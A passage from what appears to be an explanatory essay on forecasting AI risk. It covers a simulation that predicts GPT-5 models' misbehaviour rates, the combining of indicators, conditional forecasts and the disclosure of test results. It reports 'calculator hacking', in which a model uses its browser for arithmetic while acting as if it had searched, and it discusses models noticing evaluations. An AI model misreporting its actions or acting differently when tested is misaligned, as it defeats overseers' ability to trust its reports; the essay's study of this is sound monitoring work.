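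The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, released between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for the last version, GPT-5.4, are the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the earlier forecasts in hindsight.

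They compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The older tests cover only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| What the forecast had to get right | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | Older tests: 7 of 13 (54%) |
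| Direction of all changes, large and small | 20 of 27 (74%) | Older tests: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rates | 11 of 20 | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |
| The same, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | Assuming no change: 3 of 11 |
| The same, where the rate changed less | 3 of 9 | Assuming no change: 6 of 9 |

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from just five cases, all of which the simulation got right and the older tests got wrong. Three of the five concern extremist content. No model had failed any of the older tests' extremism prompts, so those tests showed no change in any of the three cases, while the real rate moved between 2.5-fold and 18-fold. The older tests could no longer distinguish between models on extremism, just as a mathematics test can't when every model gets full marks. In the other ten cases, the older tests were right seven times and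 the simulation nine times.

The 92% also covers only changes that turned out to be large, which nobody knows in advance. It would be more useful to a developer to know how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. According to the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those. That is still a good record, but the cases are few and related.

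In the main statistical test, which averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, and in those cases the simulation's errors were larger than the changes themselves. Similarly, recessions were so rare after 1987 that a constant forecast did about as well as the yield curve. A warning system is most valuable when things change, but it also has to avoid too many false alarms in quiet periods.

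Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and they estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated audit of a simulated release would have discovered it beforehand.

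The simulated conversations did look real to the model. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use, while some tests of conduct produced hundreds of times as much reasoning about graders and oversight. But the method relies on private records of users' conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced these with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The simulation still correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would behave better, so outsiders could run a weaker version themselves.

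The simulation forecasts a model's conduct in ordinary use, so it can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation. Last month's users probably didn't ask for help breaking into a hardened network, and they had no reason to ask for anything only the new model can do. The simulation can also easily miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

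Even so, the study makes numerical forecasts and then counts how many were right, which is unusual among AI warning signals. The check on GPT-5.4 used conversations from the second and third weeks after release. With 20 forecasts for every new model, OpenAI could soon have a long enough record to show whether the method was improving or becoming less accurate. Developers of capability tests could do the same by publishing, before each release, the score they expect on every test.

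### Measures that nobody produces for the test

By-product measures are harder to manipulate than test scores because changing them costs more. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest using the growth of computing power, which follows the economics of hardware, and investment, which reflects the judgement of people with money at stake. An AI company is unlikely to build a data centre it doesn't need to mislead forecasters.

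These measures are less specific than tests. A rise in investment can't show whether models have become better at hacking or at writing advertisements. Investment also depends partly on published test scores, so if contamination inflates the scores, investment may rise too and appear to confirm them.

Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra considers observed productivity, especially inside AI companies, the ultimate real-world measure. It is hard to fake for long, but hard to measure. A randomised trial by METR in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR trial suggested a speedup, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Cotra wants many more such trials, including some that companies run on their own staff. Productivity rises only after people start using a new ability, so it gives less lead time than a direct test.

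### Several indicators together

Combining indicators can make up for the weakness of each one. The table starts with the deteriorated indicator from the first section, then combines it with others of the same quality whose errors are independent. It again assumes 120 events in 1,000 months.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms followed by an event |
|---|---|---|---|
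| One indicator | 70% | 20% | 32% |
| Either of two | 91% | 36% | 26% |
| Both of two | 49% | 4% | 63% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 10% | 51% |

Three mediocre indicators do nearly as well as the original good one, which had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, if an alarm requires at least two of the three to signal. Using only two indicators and requiring both to signal produces far fewer false alarms but misses half of the events. If the three indicators always made the same mistakes, combining them would be no better than using any one of them.

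Real indicators often share errors. Stock and Watson's index missed the 1990 recession partly because several of its indicators depended on interest rates. METR's time horizon, the Epoch index and the cyber ranges all measure the same few companies' models, so if those companies delay releases, all three will be late. Adding a measure from a different source, such as productivity inside the companies, should provide more information than adding another benchmark.

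How people combine indicators also affects how easy they are to game. If people add them into one score, a firm can lower the score by changing whichever indicator is cheapest to change, as banks did with their derivatives. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a firm with three high readings has to lower two of them to turn off the warning.

Sarma and colleagues also favour following many imperfect signals over searching for one definitive measure. They want people to track these signals in real time, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. However, watching more signals gives forecasters more combinations that might fit the past by luck.

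### Forecasts that assume no response

If people can prevent an event, forecasters can protect their record by stating what they expect to happen if nobody responds. The Fed's stress test works roughly this way. It projects a bank's losses assuming the bank's balance sheet doesn't change, so a bank can't improve its result by promising to shrink once the hypothetical recession starts. If a bank sells its riskiest loans after a bad result, the sale therefore doesn't prove the projection wrong.

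Conditional forecasts are also more useful for making decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether an action would change that chance. Suppose a panel of experts thinks the risk of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack next year is 20% without new safeguards and 5% with them. If they think companies are 80% likely to introduce the safeguards, their overall forecast will be 8%. That figure leaves out the most useful thing they know, that the safeguards would lower the risk by 15 percentage points.

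However, these forecasts are hard to score. If companies add the safeguards, nobody will find out whether 20% was right. Forecasters could limit scoring to cases in which nobody responded, but those will tend to be the ones that looked least worrying, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The Fed has the same problem, because its hypothetical recession almost never happens as described.

Hospitals can get around this by randomly choosing which wards use an alarm, but nobody could ethically keep a randomly chosen AI model in public use without safeguards. Evaluators can instead forecast something that the response to a warning doesn't affect. For example, a panel of experts could predict whether the next model will break into a given range with its safeguards off, and AISI could test the prediction within days of getting access. This would test the experts' judgement of what models can do,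 but not of how often criminals would use those capabilities.

### Should AI companies report to the public or to the government?

Most of these remedies depend on who sees the results. Cotra suggests that AI companies publish their highest internal scores on important abilities, such as hacking and software engineering, every three months. A secret lead could then last only a few months.

She prefers publication mainly because nobody yet knows which indicators matter most or how to read them, and she thinks working this out requires open scientific discussion. She doubts that a small agency with too few technical staff could interpret the evidence fast enough, or raise an alarm credibly enough for others to act in time. She compares this to COVID-19, asking how governments could have won support for their measures if they alone had seen the important data. METR's time horizon is a good example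 of the benefits of openness, since Fithian's reanalysis of its tasks showed where the scale exaggerates progress.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues for confidential reporting of dual-use abilities, meaning those that can serve both attack and defence. It proposes that a coordinator inside the US government receive reports of such abilities from AI companies and independent researchers, and pass the important ones to the agencies and firms best placed to respond. Some reports would be mandatory. If a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need to know at once and in detail, but a public announcement would also alert attackers.

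Companies may also tell a regulator things they would never publish. Banks already give central banks confidential information about their risks, and Mogensen and Stockton discuss a similar arrangement for AI. Confidential reports also can't serve as advertising for a model or prompt rivals to move faster. Cotra sees the appeal, but the public would have to trust the regulator to understand the reports and act on them.

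Companies could also send their figures to an independent body that publishes only an industry-wide total. Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people could guess whose figures were whose. A total could hide the most important development. If one company's progress doubled while four others' stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%.

The current American arrangement shows the risks of secrecy. In November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing leading models. It may have good reasons, since developers can't train their models towards tests they know nothing about, and details of the tests might help attackers. But unless outsiders know what the government tests and what result counts as an alarm, they can't calculate how often its alarms are right or notice if it changes the threshold.

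Even when the Fed kept its models secret, it published the scenarios, an outline of the method and every bank's result. The government could likewise publish the abilities it tests for, its alarm levels and the number of models that reach them, while keeping the tasks secret. This wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants to check the tests, but an independent reviewer with access to the tasks could look for the kind of defects that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

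The two sides are also partly concerned with different information. Cotra focuses mostly on trends, such as benchmark scores and the share of AI research that AI does. Publishing these gives attackers little help. The case for confidentiality is strongest for specific dangerous abilities that defenders can still guard against. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell its maker first and publish the details after a fixed period, such as 90 days. A 90-day rule for dangerous AI abilities would delay each public warning by up to three months, but it would prevent the government from keeping a false alarm or a missed danger secret permanently.
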